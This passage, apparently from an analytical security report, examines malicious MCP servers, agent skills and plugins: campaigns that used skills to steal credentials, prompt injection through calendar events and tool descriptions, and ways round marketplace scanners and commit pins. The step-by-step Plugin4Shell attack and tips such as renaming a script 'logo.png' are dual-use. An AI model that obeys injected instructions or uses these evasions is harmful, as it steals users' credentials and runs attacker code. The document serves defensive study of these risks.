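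For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 listings from six registries in June and July 2025. They searched the tools in four of those registries for code flaws and found 833 vulnerable servers. The rate ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.44% in mcp.so, counting only entries from which their program could extract tools. Dividing 833 by all 67,057 listings would therefore understate the rate. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, a much higher confirmation rate than the census's scanner had for command injection.

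Li and Gao also looked for servers that an outsider could take over without changing their code. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and another 304 that pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. Anyone could register these names and publish a harmful server behind an existing listing, a risk that a scan of the current code would not detect.

Guo and colleagues found that 11.2% of the valid servers from their six catalogues contain code that may call sensitive interfaces, such as those that handle sign-in. Such access indicates how much damage a compromised server might do, but it doesn't by itself make a server unsafe. An email server, for example, has to touch sensitive data. The researchers also found that 21.9% of servers had received no update for over a year, so nobody was likely to be fixing newly discovered flaws.

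*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article that the security vendor OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, examines where 15,465 public servers from five registries are hosted. Many shared a host, so the analysis covers 5,095 distinct host names. About 15.6% of these were outside the United States, and 0.45% used services that let people run a public server from a personal computer. Another 2.3% no longer led anywhere, including six on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year. Those six are a clear danger because a buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. Hosting outside the United States matters mainly when a company restricts where its data may go. OX's figures don't measure the quality of the servers' code.

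The reported rate of vulnerable servers can vary several-fold depending on which total is used. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 listings from nine registries and obtained scan results for 4,292 servers that people can run on their own devices. The scanner flagged potential vulnerabilities in 2,818 servers, which is 66% of those with scan results but 13% of all listings. Neither figure is a rate of confirmed flaws.

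Counting findings instead of servers can also inflate a figure. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,121 servers and obtained 27,123 reports of possible flaws. A single server can produce many reports, and the researchers warn that their total does not measure how common flaws are. They tested 150 of the reports in an isolated environment and confirmed 124.

Their work also suggests that simpler scans miss some flaws. About 31% of the reports involve two or more tools on the same server. In one example, one tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another saves text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to save a blocked command in a file, then run the file with the first. Someone who checks each tool separately could approve both.

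The highest figure comes from *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested live servers reachable over the internet and found that 91.8% had no OAuth sign-in. In the census, only 9.57% of servers were flagged for unauthenticated exposure, but it covered mostly code that people run themselves and looked for specific risky settings. A live server without OAuth may still use access keys, or may offer only public information that needs no protection. A more worrying result is that 687 tools could run operating system commands without any access control. Between two rounds of testing about 72 hours apart, 41.6% of the servers disappeared, so even an accurate count would soon be out of date.

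### Few known malicious tool servers

The best-known malicious tool server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, which had no involvement in it. Koi Security, a company that sells protection against harmful software packages, exposed it in September 2025. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as users expected, but the next added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled, including any invoices, password resets or internal documents.

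The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that about a fifth of weekly downloads represented active users. Nobody has published a count of the actual victims.

Surveys have found few other cases. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, but most were demonstrations, including one named "damn-vulnerable-MCP-server". Five others only contained instructions for the model to call another tool, apparently without bad intent.

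This may partly reflect how researchers search. Most of the surveys check for known coding mistakes, and the harmful line in postmark-mcp wasn't one. It added a hidden recipient to emails, which is a normal feature of email software, so a scanner would have to distinguish this unauthorized recipient from a legitimate one.

### Malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace

Researchers have documented far more malicious skills than malicious tool servers. The first large wave hit OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Its official marketplace is ClawHub.

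According to OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports more than 230 up to 1 February. The earlier cut-off may explain part of the difference.

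Most of the skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. Their instructions required users to first install other software, which was malware. It ran on macOS and Windows, and all the skills used the same control server, which suggests that a single group was behind them. The attackers wanted to steal the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and exchange accounts, passwords saved in browsers, and the SSH credentials developers use to log in to other machines.

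The security company Trend Micro analysed one macOS version, a variant of Atomic macOS Stealer, which its makers rent out to criminals. The variant also copied files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and took passwords from Apple's own password store and from KeePass, a separate password program.

Other attackers were active on ClawHub at the same time, some of them reaching few users. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake version of the marketplace's management tool. The original fake disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February, but a variant that was still available had been installed nearly 100 times.

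Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious in the marketplace's early period vary about tenfold. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites security vendor Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed carried malicious code. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later count by Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the marketplace. But Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 of 3,984 skills as malicious, about 2%.

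Snyk's figure is low because it includes only skills that its staff had examined by hand, and they had not had time to examine every skill their scanner flagged. The high figures are due in large part to mass uploading on a small, new marketplace. Attackers republish the same skill under new names, and even Snyk counted each copy separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflect a few large campaigns, so the fifth of listings counted as malicious did not come from hundreds of separate attackers.

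Most of those 703 skills used ordinary malware techniques, but some exploited how agents work. For example, a skill called project-init used the agent's own hooks so that, after a single use, every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. Deleting such a skill may not be enough, because the hook can remain.

Attacks on OpenClaw users continued after February. *SKILLLITE* mentions a June 2026 warning from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, about a skill named "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked both developers and agents into running harmful installation steps.

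### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

In August 2026, the security company Zenity revealed a slower campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under names that were easy to mistake for the originals. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had enough installs, the attackers added instructions for the agent to gather credentials and send them out.

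The list of targets shows that the attackers were interested in developers. It included SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, access tokens for code repositories and package libraries, and the settings files where projects store secrets. Any of these could let an attacker into an employer's systems.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports a displayed install count of more than 1.7 million for one family of these skills. An archived copy of skills.sh shows them among the trending skills on 11 July, three weeks before Zenity noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft have since removed the skills that Zenity identified, but removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete the copies on people's computers, so users have to delete those themselves.

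Zenity cautions that the 1.7 million figure represents total downloads, not individual people, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One person may install several skills from the family or install the same one repeatedly, and automated systems can add to the count each time they set up a new machine. The total may also include installs from before the skills became harmful. It isn't a count of victims, because a download doesn't show whether an agent ever used the skill or whether any credentials were stolen.

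A download count can also understate the number of users. If a developer installs a skill once and saves it in a shared project, the whole team may use it. The count is most useful as a rough sign of how many people a campaign could have reached.

A high count can mislead people choosing a skill. The attackers waited for the numbers to grow before they added the harmful instructions, so by then the count mostly reflected trust in an earlier, harmless version. A place on the trending list also helped more people find the skills.

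### What share of skills is malicious

Large surveys have found much lower rates outside ClawHub's first months. Three academic-style studies and one company have each examined around 100,000 skills or more.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains its method in the most detail. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake access keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two reviewers examined the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

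Fewer than 4% of the flagged skills were confirmed, which explains why surveys that stop at flagging give such high figures. An earlier study found risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, and a Cisco scanner rated 10.7% as critical, but neither established whether anyone meant harm. However, Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds at a time, so they could have missed attacks that wait longer or need a particular trigger.

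The researchers attribute 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills to a single actor who impersonated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The other counts come from *MalSkills* (2026), *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) and the antivirus company ESET's 2026 threat report.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
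|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 from three marketplaces | 82 with hidden malicious code or instructions | 0.06% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET | 900,000 from popular repositories | Over 3,000 | 0.33% |

These shares are closer to minimums than to full counts, since each study confirmed only what its tools had flagged. The studies also use different definitions. The lowest figure covers only skills that conceal their purpose, so it excludes tools openly meant for attacking computers, which security testers use legitimately and don't harm the person who installs them.

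ESET's figure appears to include some of these. The malicious skills it counted include some that use Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting passwords from Windows. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some of the skills are traps for ordinary users, while others are openly offered to attackers. ESET also found "security" skills that were harmless but gave no protection.

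Palmer reports that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the reporting period, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. But the total number of public skills has also increased 13-fold from about 60,000 at the start of 2026, according to Tech Edition's *ESET commits €40 million to AI security*. The rise in malicious skills may therefore reflect this overall growth rather than an increase in the danger of a typical skill.

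Many of these figures come from ESET, Zenity, Snyk, OX Security, Koi Security, Trend Micro, Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender and Cisco, which all sell defences. ESET's results appeared alongside news of its €40 million investment in AI security. These companies have a reason to publicise large numbers, especially counts of unconfirmed "suspicious" items. Their reports of specific campaigns are easier to trust because others can examine the same files, and in Zenity's case the platforms removed the skills. University researchers, including Kraishan, Li and Gao, and Liu and colleagues, produced the figures with the most thorough manual checks.

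## What does a marketplace's review establish?

A catalogue listing can mean that someone typed in a name and a link, or that a reviewer tried every tool. Even Anthropic, which publishes detailed listing rules, doesn't audit the security of the servers it lists. The table orders the common kinds of check from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it establishes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
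| Open listing | Someone submitted a name and a link | MCP.so | Who the publisher is and what the code does |
| Control of a name | The publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name | The official MCP registry | What the code does |
| Automated scan | A program found no sign of the problems it looks for | Anthropic's "Community" connectors | Problems the scanner doesn't recognise or can't see |
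| Review against listing criteria | The item met the catalogue's rules when reviewers tried it | Anthropic's "Verified" connectors | Flaws that normal use doesn't reveal |
| Security audit | A specialist searched the code and design for flaws | None of these catalogues | Flaws the specialist missed, and later changes |

### The official registry

According to the Model Context Protocol project, Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft back the official MCP registry, which is still in preview. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, using a GitHub account, a domain's DNS records or a file on the domain's website. This makes it hard for a stranger to publish under a company's domain, but the stranger can still register a similar domain and publish under that.

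The MCP Registry's operators leave code scanning to others. Under its moderation policy, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They don't remove buggy servers or servers with security vulnerabilities, so the weaknesses that Kraishan's census found in the registry don't break its rules.

The operators want the registry to stay open and expect stricter catalogues to build on it. These "subregistries" can copy its entries and add user ratings, download counts and scan results. Two catalogues may therefore list the same server after very different checks.

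### Anthropic's directory

When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic automatically scans it for policy compliance and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". Anthropic may then give connectors that seem highly useful a slower review, in which staff run a functional test of each tool. Connectors that pass get the "Verified" label. Because Anthropic selects connectors for this review by usefulness, a risky connector that few people need may never receive it.

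Several of the listing rules for Anthropic's directory address attacks described earlier. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. Tools that only read data must be separate from tools that change it, so that the agent program can treat them differently. The directory also excludes software that transfers money or cryptocurrency. Its policy requires developers to control every web address their software connects to and to provide a test account with sample data.

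A functional test can confirm that a tool works as described, but not that it does nothing else. The malicious postmark-mcp package would probably have passed such a test, because it delivered the user's email correctly while also sending a copy to its developer.

Anthropic's pages differ on how much security checking a Verified label implies. *Connector verification* describes connectors with this label as reviewed "for quality and security". In its guide for Claude Code administrators, Anthropic says it reviews connectors against its listing criteria but "doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server". Both statements can be true if the security part of the review consists of checking connectors against those criteria. The label therefore isn't reliable evidence that anyone has searched the code for flaws.

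The labels also have little effect on what a connector can do. A Community connector's tools run the same way as a Verified connector's, although Claude shows a reminder before a user connects a Community connector.

### A catalogue that scores projects

The software company Stacklok runs a registry for ToolHive, its program for running tool servers in containers. Stacklok scores each project on required, expected and recommended features, and separates "Verified" servers from "Experimental/Community" ones. Automated checks rerun regularly, while people assess things such as documentation quality.

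The criteria include an open-source licence and minimum numbers of GitHub stars and maintainers. These help exclude abandoned projects, but Kraishan's census showed that neither stars nor a licence is good evidence of safe code.

### Uploading a malicious server

In 2025, Song and colleagues tested the checks at three large catalogues, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. They built a server with a weather tool that called a suspicious function. They gave this function a name one letter different from that of a harmless function in the same file, and used blank lines to push the suspicious one far down the page. They also stated in the project's documentation that the server simulated an attack.

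All three catalogues accepted the server without a warning. Smithery put a "scanned" label on servers that its automated tools had inspected. Glama gave every server a security label and labelled this one "safe to use".

For ethical reasons, the suspicious function in the test did nothing harmful, so a scanner looking for dangerous operations had none to find. The result mainly shows that either nobody at the catalogues read the documentation or nobody acted on it. The test also used only one server, and the catalogues may have changed their checks since.

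The researchers also noticed that developers submitted only a name and a GitHub address, and that the catalogues didn't keep a copy of the code. A label therefore referred to a project that its owner could edit at any time.

### Whether users can spot what reviewers miss

In a test using the same researchers' mock catalogue, 15 of the 20 participants chose at least one of the four malicious servers, each of which used a different type of attack. The catalogue included descriptions, source code and setup instructions. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, research institutes and personal recommendations, and 18 of the 20 already knew something about MCP.

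Participants picked an average of 3.15 of the 13 servers for their travel-planning agent. Someone picking three at random would choose at least one malicious server about 71% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance. This may be partly because some malicious servers, such as one presented as a weather service, suited the task.

After a warning that four servers were malicious, the 20 participants correctly identified a malicious server 23 times out of a possible 80. The six who worked in security did so 13 times out of 24, and the other 14 did so 10 times out of 56. Most participants looked through the source code, and 19 of the 20 had little confidence in their answers.

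Finally, the researchers revealed the malicious servers and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly. Only one person understood the rug pull, in which a developer makes a harmful change after users have come to trust the server.

At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances made them more trusting and less watchful. An undeserved label can be worse than no label, because it makes the few users who might have found the problem less likely to look for it.

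### A planted skill that passed the scanners

The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on an experiment by AIR, a security company, on how people decide to trust a skill. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage and presented it as a tool for building web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub skill collection with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the collection's star count. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

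Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones used by the registry skills.sh. The skill's files contained nothing harmful, only an instruction for the agent to install some software by following the steps on a website that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first, the site led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script.

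AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which based its count on these messages. Nobody else has confirmed the number. *Plugin4Shell*, a later AIR report, describes the same experiment as having "seized control" of the agents, a much stronger claim than collecting email addresses. AIR has a commercial interest in such results because it sells Air Marketplace, a managed catalogue that competes with the open ones.

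Independent evidence supports the method. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Attackers in real campaigns have also kept the submitted skill clean and put the harmful part on an outside website.

A person applying written rules might have stopped AIR's skill, which the scanners did not stop. Anthropic's directory policy forbids skills that direct Claude to fetch its instructions from outside sources. The reviewer checklist in Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* also includes confirming that links lead to the expected domains. Either check could have led a reviewer to question the skill before the linked page changed.

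### Flaws in listed desktop extensions

A review needs to catch serious flaws as well as malicious items. Koi Security found serious flaws in three desktop extensions that Anthropic had written, published and promoted itself. The extensions connected Claude Desktop to the Chrome browser, Apple's iMessage and Apple Notes, and together had more than 350,000 downloads.

All three extensions had the same command injection flaw. They inserted text from the model into commands in AppleScript, Apple's automation language, without checking it. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page that led Claude to open a specially written web address. The Mac would then run part of that address as a command, with the user's permissions.

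Koi reported the flaws on 3 July 2025. Anthropic confirmed them as high severity, with a score of 8.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for rating security flaws. It began partial fixes that month and released complete ones on 28 August, eight weeks after the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Koi confirmed the fixes on 19 September and published its findings in November.

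The directory's operator had written these extensions itself, so they had the strongest trust signals a directory can offer. Command injection is one of the oldest and best-understood types of flaw, and a competent code audit should include a check for it. The three cases show that a respected publisher and a prominent listing don't rule out such flaws, but they can't establish how common the flaws are in the directory.

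LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (February 2026) describes a problem that even a code audit of each extension might miss. LayerX, a browser security company, connected Claude Desktop to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the user's computer. It then added a calendar event containing instructions to download a code project and run it.

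The researchers asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude treated this as permission to follow the event's instructions and ran the code without a confirmation prompt. LayerX says the problem affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. It rated the severity 10, the maximum score.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company as saying it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has installed these tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advises users to be as careful with tool servers as with any other third-party software.

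LayerX and Anthropic disagree mostly about who is responsible. LayerX wants the agent program to stop calendar text from reaching a tool that can run code unless the user explicitly agrees. Anthropic leaves that decision to the user who installs the tools and sets their permissions. LayerX's figure may overstate how many people were exposed, because the attack needs the right combination of tools and permission for them to run without asking.

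As in the garden party example, both tools did their jobs, so a marketplace that examines items separately could approve both.

### How scanners reach a verdict

A pattern scanner searches files for text or code that often accompanies a known problem, such as a command built from unchecked input. It's fast, cheap to run, and returns the same result every time, but it raises many false alarms, as the census showed. An attacker can also avoid a pattern by rewording an instruction or splitting a command into parts.

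A model-based scanner uses a language model to judge whether the files look malicious. The model can compare what a skill claims to do with what its instructions would make an agent do, so it can detect a suspicious request that matches no known pattern. The result depends on which model the scanner uses, and the model may miss invisible characters that a computer acts on.

Both kinds of scanner check only the material they receive. AIR's skill passed because the important text was on a website outside the package. Attackers can also run many scanners themselves, as Trail of Bits pointed out, and keep changing a skill until it passes.

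Scanners also often disagree, according to research cited by The Hacker News. Some disagreement is natural, because one product may look for stolen passwords and another for careless code, but a verdict can still depend on the choice of scanner. Using several scanners would probably catch more problems, but there would be more false alarms to sort through, and all of the scanners could still miss the same external link.

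### Skill scanning in Claude Desktop

Anthropic documents one model-based scanner in detail. It is part of the Claude Desktop edition for organisations that get their models through a third party, and it is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, the application scans each skill that a user creates, uploads or edits in it, and the user must wait for the result before using the skill.

The application sends the text of the skill's files to a Claude model at the organisation's own model provider. It prefers an Opus model, then Sonnet, then Haiku. Anthropic warns that the quality of the scan depends on the model, so an organisation that offers its staff only a small, cheap model also gets a weaker scanner. There are four possible results:

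- **Pass:** the scan found no sign of malice, and the user can use the skill.
- **Caution:** the scan found something that might be unsafe but couldn't confirm it. The user can still use the skill.
- **Blocked:** the skill failed, and nobody can override the result, not even an administrator. The user can correct the skill and upload it again.
- **Not reviewed:** the scan produced no result, for example because the model provider returned an error. The user can't use the skill until a scan succeeds.

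Some skills never reach the scanner because the application won't save them. It rejects a skill that has a text file larger than 100 KB or more than 400 KB of text in total. It also rejects compiled programs, archives, and Word, Excel or PowerPoint files. These limits keep out material that the model can't read properly, but they also exclude some legitimate skills, such as one that includes a company's Word template.

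The scanner also skips images, PDFs and some lists of software dependencies, based on their file names. An attacker could therefore hide a script from the scanner by naming it "logo.png" and include an instruction elsewhere in the skill for the agent to run it.

The application removes or replaces invisible characters before the scan, then saves the changed text. This brings the saved file closer to what the model examined, but it can break a skill, for instance by invalidating a script's digital signature. The application doesn't tell the user about the changes or keep the original.

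The largest gap is that Claude Desktop doesn't scan plugins or the skills inside them, so a user could repackage a blocked skill as a plugin unless the administrator has disabled user plugins. The application does ask users to confirm before installing a plugin from outside the organisation. Skills saved before scanning began also remain usable, and the application doesn't scan them until someone saves them again.

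Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a similar feature with different coverage in the Claude Enterprise plan. An administrator who knows one product could easily make wrong assumptions about the other.

| | Claude Desktop on third-party models | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On, if the organisation had made no choice before 2 October 2026 |
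| Scans uploaded skills | Yes | Yes |
| Scans skills that users create with Claude | Yes | No |
| Scans plugins and their hooks | No | Yes |
| Scans tool servers | No | No |
| Who can override a block | Nobody | An owner or other authorised manager, for that version only |

Neither feature scans tool servers, which include the most powerful code an agent is likely to load. Anthropic also says that a pass from either one doesn't guarantee a skill is safe. The Enterprise scanner looks for skills built to misuse their access, so a poorly written skill that accidentally deletes the wrong files could pass.

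### What curation adds

Curation still has advantages over letting people install whatever they find. Most simply, a catalogue's operators can remove malware once somebody has identified it. Many attackers reuse their work, as the hundreds of near-identical skills on ClawHub showed, so recognising one malicious item can help operators find the rest. After Liu and colleagues reported the malicious skills from their survey, the registries removed 93.6% of them within 30 days.

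According to an article in The Hacker News contributed by OX Security, Google's Android store had an automated malware scanner called Bouncer in 2012, and researchers got malware past it. The article's claim that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent is too broad, because Anthropic scans submissions to its directory. Bouncer's failure against skilled researchers is also weak evidence of how well it stopped ordinary criminals, who may put less effort into each app.

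Curation can also make publishers easier to hold responsible. Anthropic requires developers to provide verified contact details and, under its directory terms, to accept reports of security flaws and investigate them with reasonable care. The Koi case shows the value of having someone to contact, since the developer of an abandoned GitHub project might never have answered. Anthropic ran a reporting programme, confirmed the flaws and released a fix, which the automatic updates for directory extensions could then deliver to users.

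The LayerX case shows the limit of this advantage, since a publisher or operator can receive a report and decide that the problem isn't theirs to fix. The directory terms give Anthropic the right to test listed software at any time but don't oblige it to monitor that software. Anthropic says in its directory policy that it conducts "initial and ongoing reviews", but the policy doesn't set a schedule for them.

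Finally, an operator can withdraw a listing. Anthropic may remove any item from its directory at any time and for any reason. In the official registry, a removed server's status changes to "deleted", but its details remain available to other catalogues. The MCP Registry guidance recommends that those catalogues keep the status up to date, but their operators decide whether to drop the server. A person who finds a malicious server must also report it to the service that hosts the package, because the registry holds only a description of the server and can't take down the code.

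Withdrawing a listing protects people who haven't installed the item yet. It doesn't necessarily remove the copies already on people's computers, as Zenity's cloned skills showed. To remove those copies, an organisation needs to know which of its devices have the item and be able to uninstall it.

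## Does the reviewed version stay the installed version?

A reviewer examines the files as they are on the day of the review. The catalogue then usually lists the item by name, and that name can lead to different files a week later. Unless something ties the name to the reviewed files, the approval also applies to whatever the publisher puts there next.

Most plugins and skills come from repositories managed with Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Git stores each saved state of a project as a "commit". A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever a developer adds one, so a catalogue entry that names only a branch points to whichever commit is newest at the time. Package libraries such as npm also have movable labels, including "latest". The owner of a web address can change what it returns at any time.

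According to Red Hat (2026), if a Claude Code plugin isn't pinned to an exact version, each reinstallation fetches the newest code on the default branch, so one harmful commit is enough to reach every later user. The user approves only the installation, not each script or tool server that the plugin's skills later call.

A rug pull exploits this gap. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the reviewer, because the harmful part doesn't exist yet during the review. The developer of postmark-mcp waited until the package's 16th version to add the harmful code, and AIR changed a web page without changing the files of its test skill. The attacker may also be an outsider who has stolen the developer's password or taken over an abandoned repository.

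### How often listed servers change

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 4,547 (51.1%) changed their description, packages or remote address at least once. At least one change was silent in 40.6% of the servers, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

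The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. For about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change, the developer had rewritten the summary in the registry's listing, perhaps only to correct a spelling mistake. That summary is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads.

Other changes affect approvals more directly. About 11% of the servers added a package to their listing, so anyone who had approved the server by name would also have approved code that nobody had reviewed. Another 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. A program that looks up one of these servers by name will send its requests, including any private data in them, to a machine the reviewer never considered.

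Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 moves were malicious, and most were probably routine. A developer might change hosting companies or replace a trial address with a proper domain. But an attacker who takes over the developer's account and redirects the server produces the same kind of record. The registry shows the old and new addresses but not the reason for the change, and the Model Context Protocol has no way to notify programs that already use the server. An agent program therefore can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and a person might have to ask the developer.

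The census couldn't measure changes to the tools themselves. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, because the registry has no place for them. A developer could add hidden instructions to a tool description, or give a harmless-looking tool a new function, without altering anything in the registry.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This overstates the problem somewhat, since developers often correct a listing soon after publishing it, and those early corrections don't affect someone who installs the server months later. But the median gap between changed versions was only one day, so an annual review would miss many changes.

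Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign. Servers with at least one silent change had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity flag from the census's scanner. The flags include false alarms, and the comparison doesn't show causation. Kraishan's explanation is that careless developers tend to produce both. A reviewer can see a server's change history without reading any code, so it is an easy way to decide which servers to examine more closely.

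Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions with each version, and that agent programs ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until then, an agent program can save a server's host name and package digest (a kind of fingerprint) when it first uses the server, and warn the user if either changes. This doesn't protect against a server that was harmful from the start.

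### What a pin can fix

The simplest way to pin a server to one release is to specify an exact version number. Otherwise, a configuration line that starts a weather server through a package runner can fetch a newer release than the one the reviewer tested. Pinning the version works as long as nobody can replace the files behind that number. The number itself doesn't prevent replacement, though older package registries made published versions permanent in response to attacks.

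A commit hash is stronger because Git computes this 40-character string from the project's contents and history, so any change to the code produces a different hash. A file digest works similarly for a single file, such as a desktop extension. The device computes the digest of the file it received and refuses to install the file if that digest differs from the one the reviewer recorded. The recorded digest has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because an attacker who controls the download server can replace both the file and any digest stored there.

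With signing, the publisher uses a private key to produce a signature for each file, and the device checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this file. The same public key works for future versions, which makes updates convenient, but a publisher who turns dishonest can also sign a harmful version and the device will accept it. A digest check would block that version, because the reviewer never recorded its digest. Kraishan notes that signing and similar safeguards, which other package libraries have developed over a decade, are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

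| What the approval records | What it fixes for a local server | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Package name or branch | Only where to look | All of the code |
| Exact version number | The release, if nobody can replace its files | Libraries that the server downloads separately |
| Commit hash | The project's files, if the agent program checks what arrived | Libraries and web pages outside the repository |
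| File digest | Everything in the file, including any libraries packed inside it | Anything the program downloads after installation |
| Publisher's signature | Who signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whatever the publisher signs next |

A local server usually depends on libraries by other developers, and if its author hasn't fixed their versions, two installations of the same pinned server can contain different code. A desktop extension carries its libraries in the same archive, so one digest covers them all. Pinning would not have stopped AIR's test skill, because the instructions that changed were on a website.

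None of these methods keeps a remote server's code at the reviewed version, because that code never reaches the user's device. An administrator can pin the server's address, and an encrypted connection can confirm that the agent has reached the holder of that address, but neither shows which program is running there. The operator could change the program after the review, or make it respond differently to reviewers than to other users.

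An agent program could save a copy of a remote server's tool definitions and warn the user when they change. This would catch a newly poisoned description, but not an operator who leaves the descriptions alone and starts keeping copies of the data that agents send. Approving a remote server is therefore mostly a judgement about its operator.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin also depends on the program that enforces it. On 17 September 2026, AIR reported a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four coding agents could install plugins pinned to a commit, but they only requested that commit and never verified that they had received it.

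To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, or the new owner of a repository that has changed hands. The marketplace itself can be entirely trustworthy. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack works as follows:

1. A reviewer approves a plugin, and the marketplace records the hash of the approved commit.
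2. The attacker adds a branch to the repository and uses that hash as the branch's name. The branch contains different code, and the attacker makes it the default.
3. The agent program downloads the repository and asks Git for the pinned hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and it chooses the branch.
4. The agent program installs the attacker's code and reports a successful installation of the pinned commit.

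Gemini CLI had a related flaw. It downloaded the correct commit, then referred to it by FETCH_HEAD, a name Git uses for the most recent download. An attacker could name a branch FETCH_HEAD, and Git would again select the branch.

AIR and later coverage of the flaw both stress that the user doesn't need to click anything when automatic updates are on. The record on the device still contains the approved hash, so an administrator who compares it with the marketplace's catalogue will find no difference.

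The missing check takes one line of code, according to coverage of the findings by AIR. After Git places the files on disk, the agent program should get the full hash of the checked-out commit from Git, compare it with the pin, and stop if they don't match.

A marketplace can't make this check for its users, because the agent program does the downloading. The marketplace can reduce the danger by accepting only repositories on hosts that reject branch names shaped like commit hashes, which AIR says effectively means GitHub. This doesn't protect Gemini CLI users, because that program's flaw involves a different name.

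The same detail means that fewer users were exposed to the attack than AIR's claim of "millions of agents affected" might suggest. Claude Code users whose plugins all came from GitHub had a flawed program, but the attack wouldn't have worked through those plugins. Users with plugins from other hosts were at greatest risk, and those hosts could include a company's own Git server if an attacker got into it.

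AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. By late September, two had fixed it.

| Product | Fixed version | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August |
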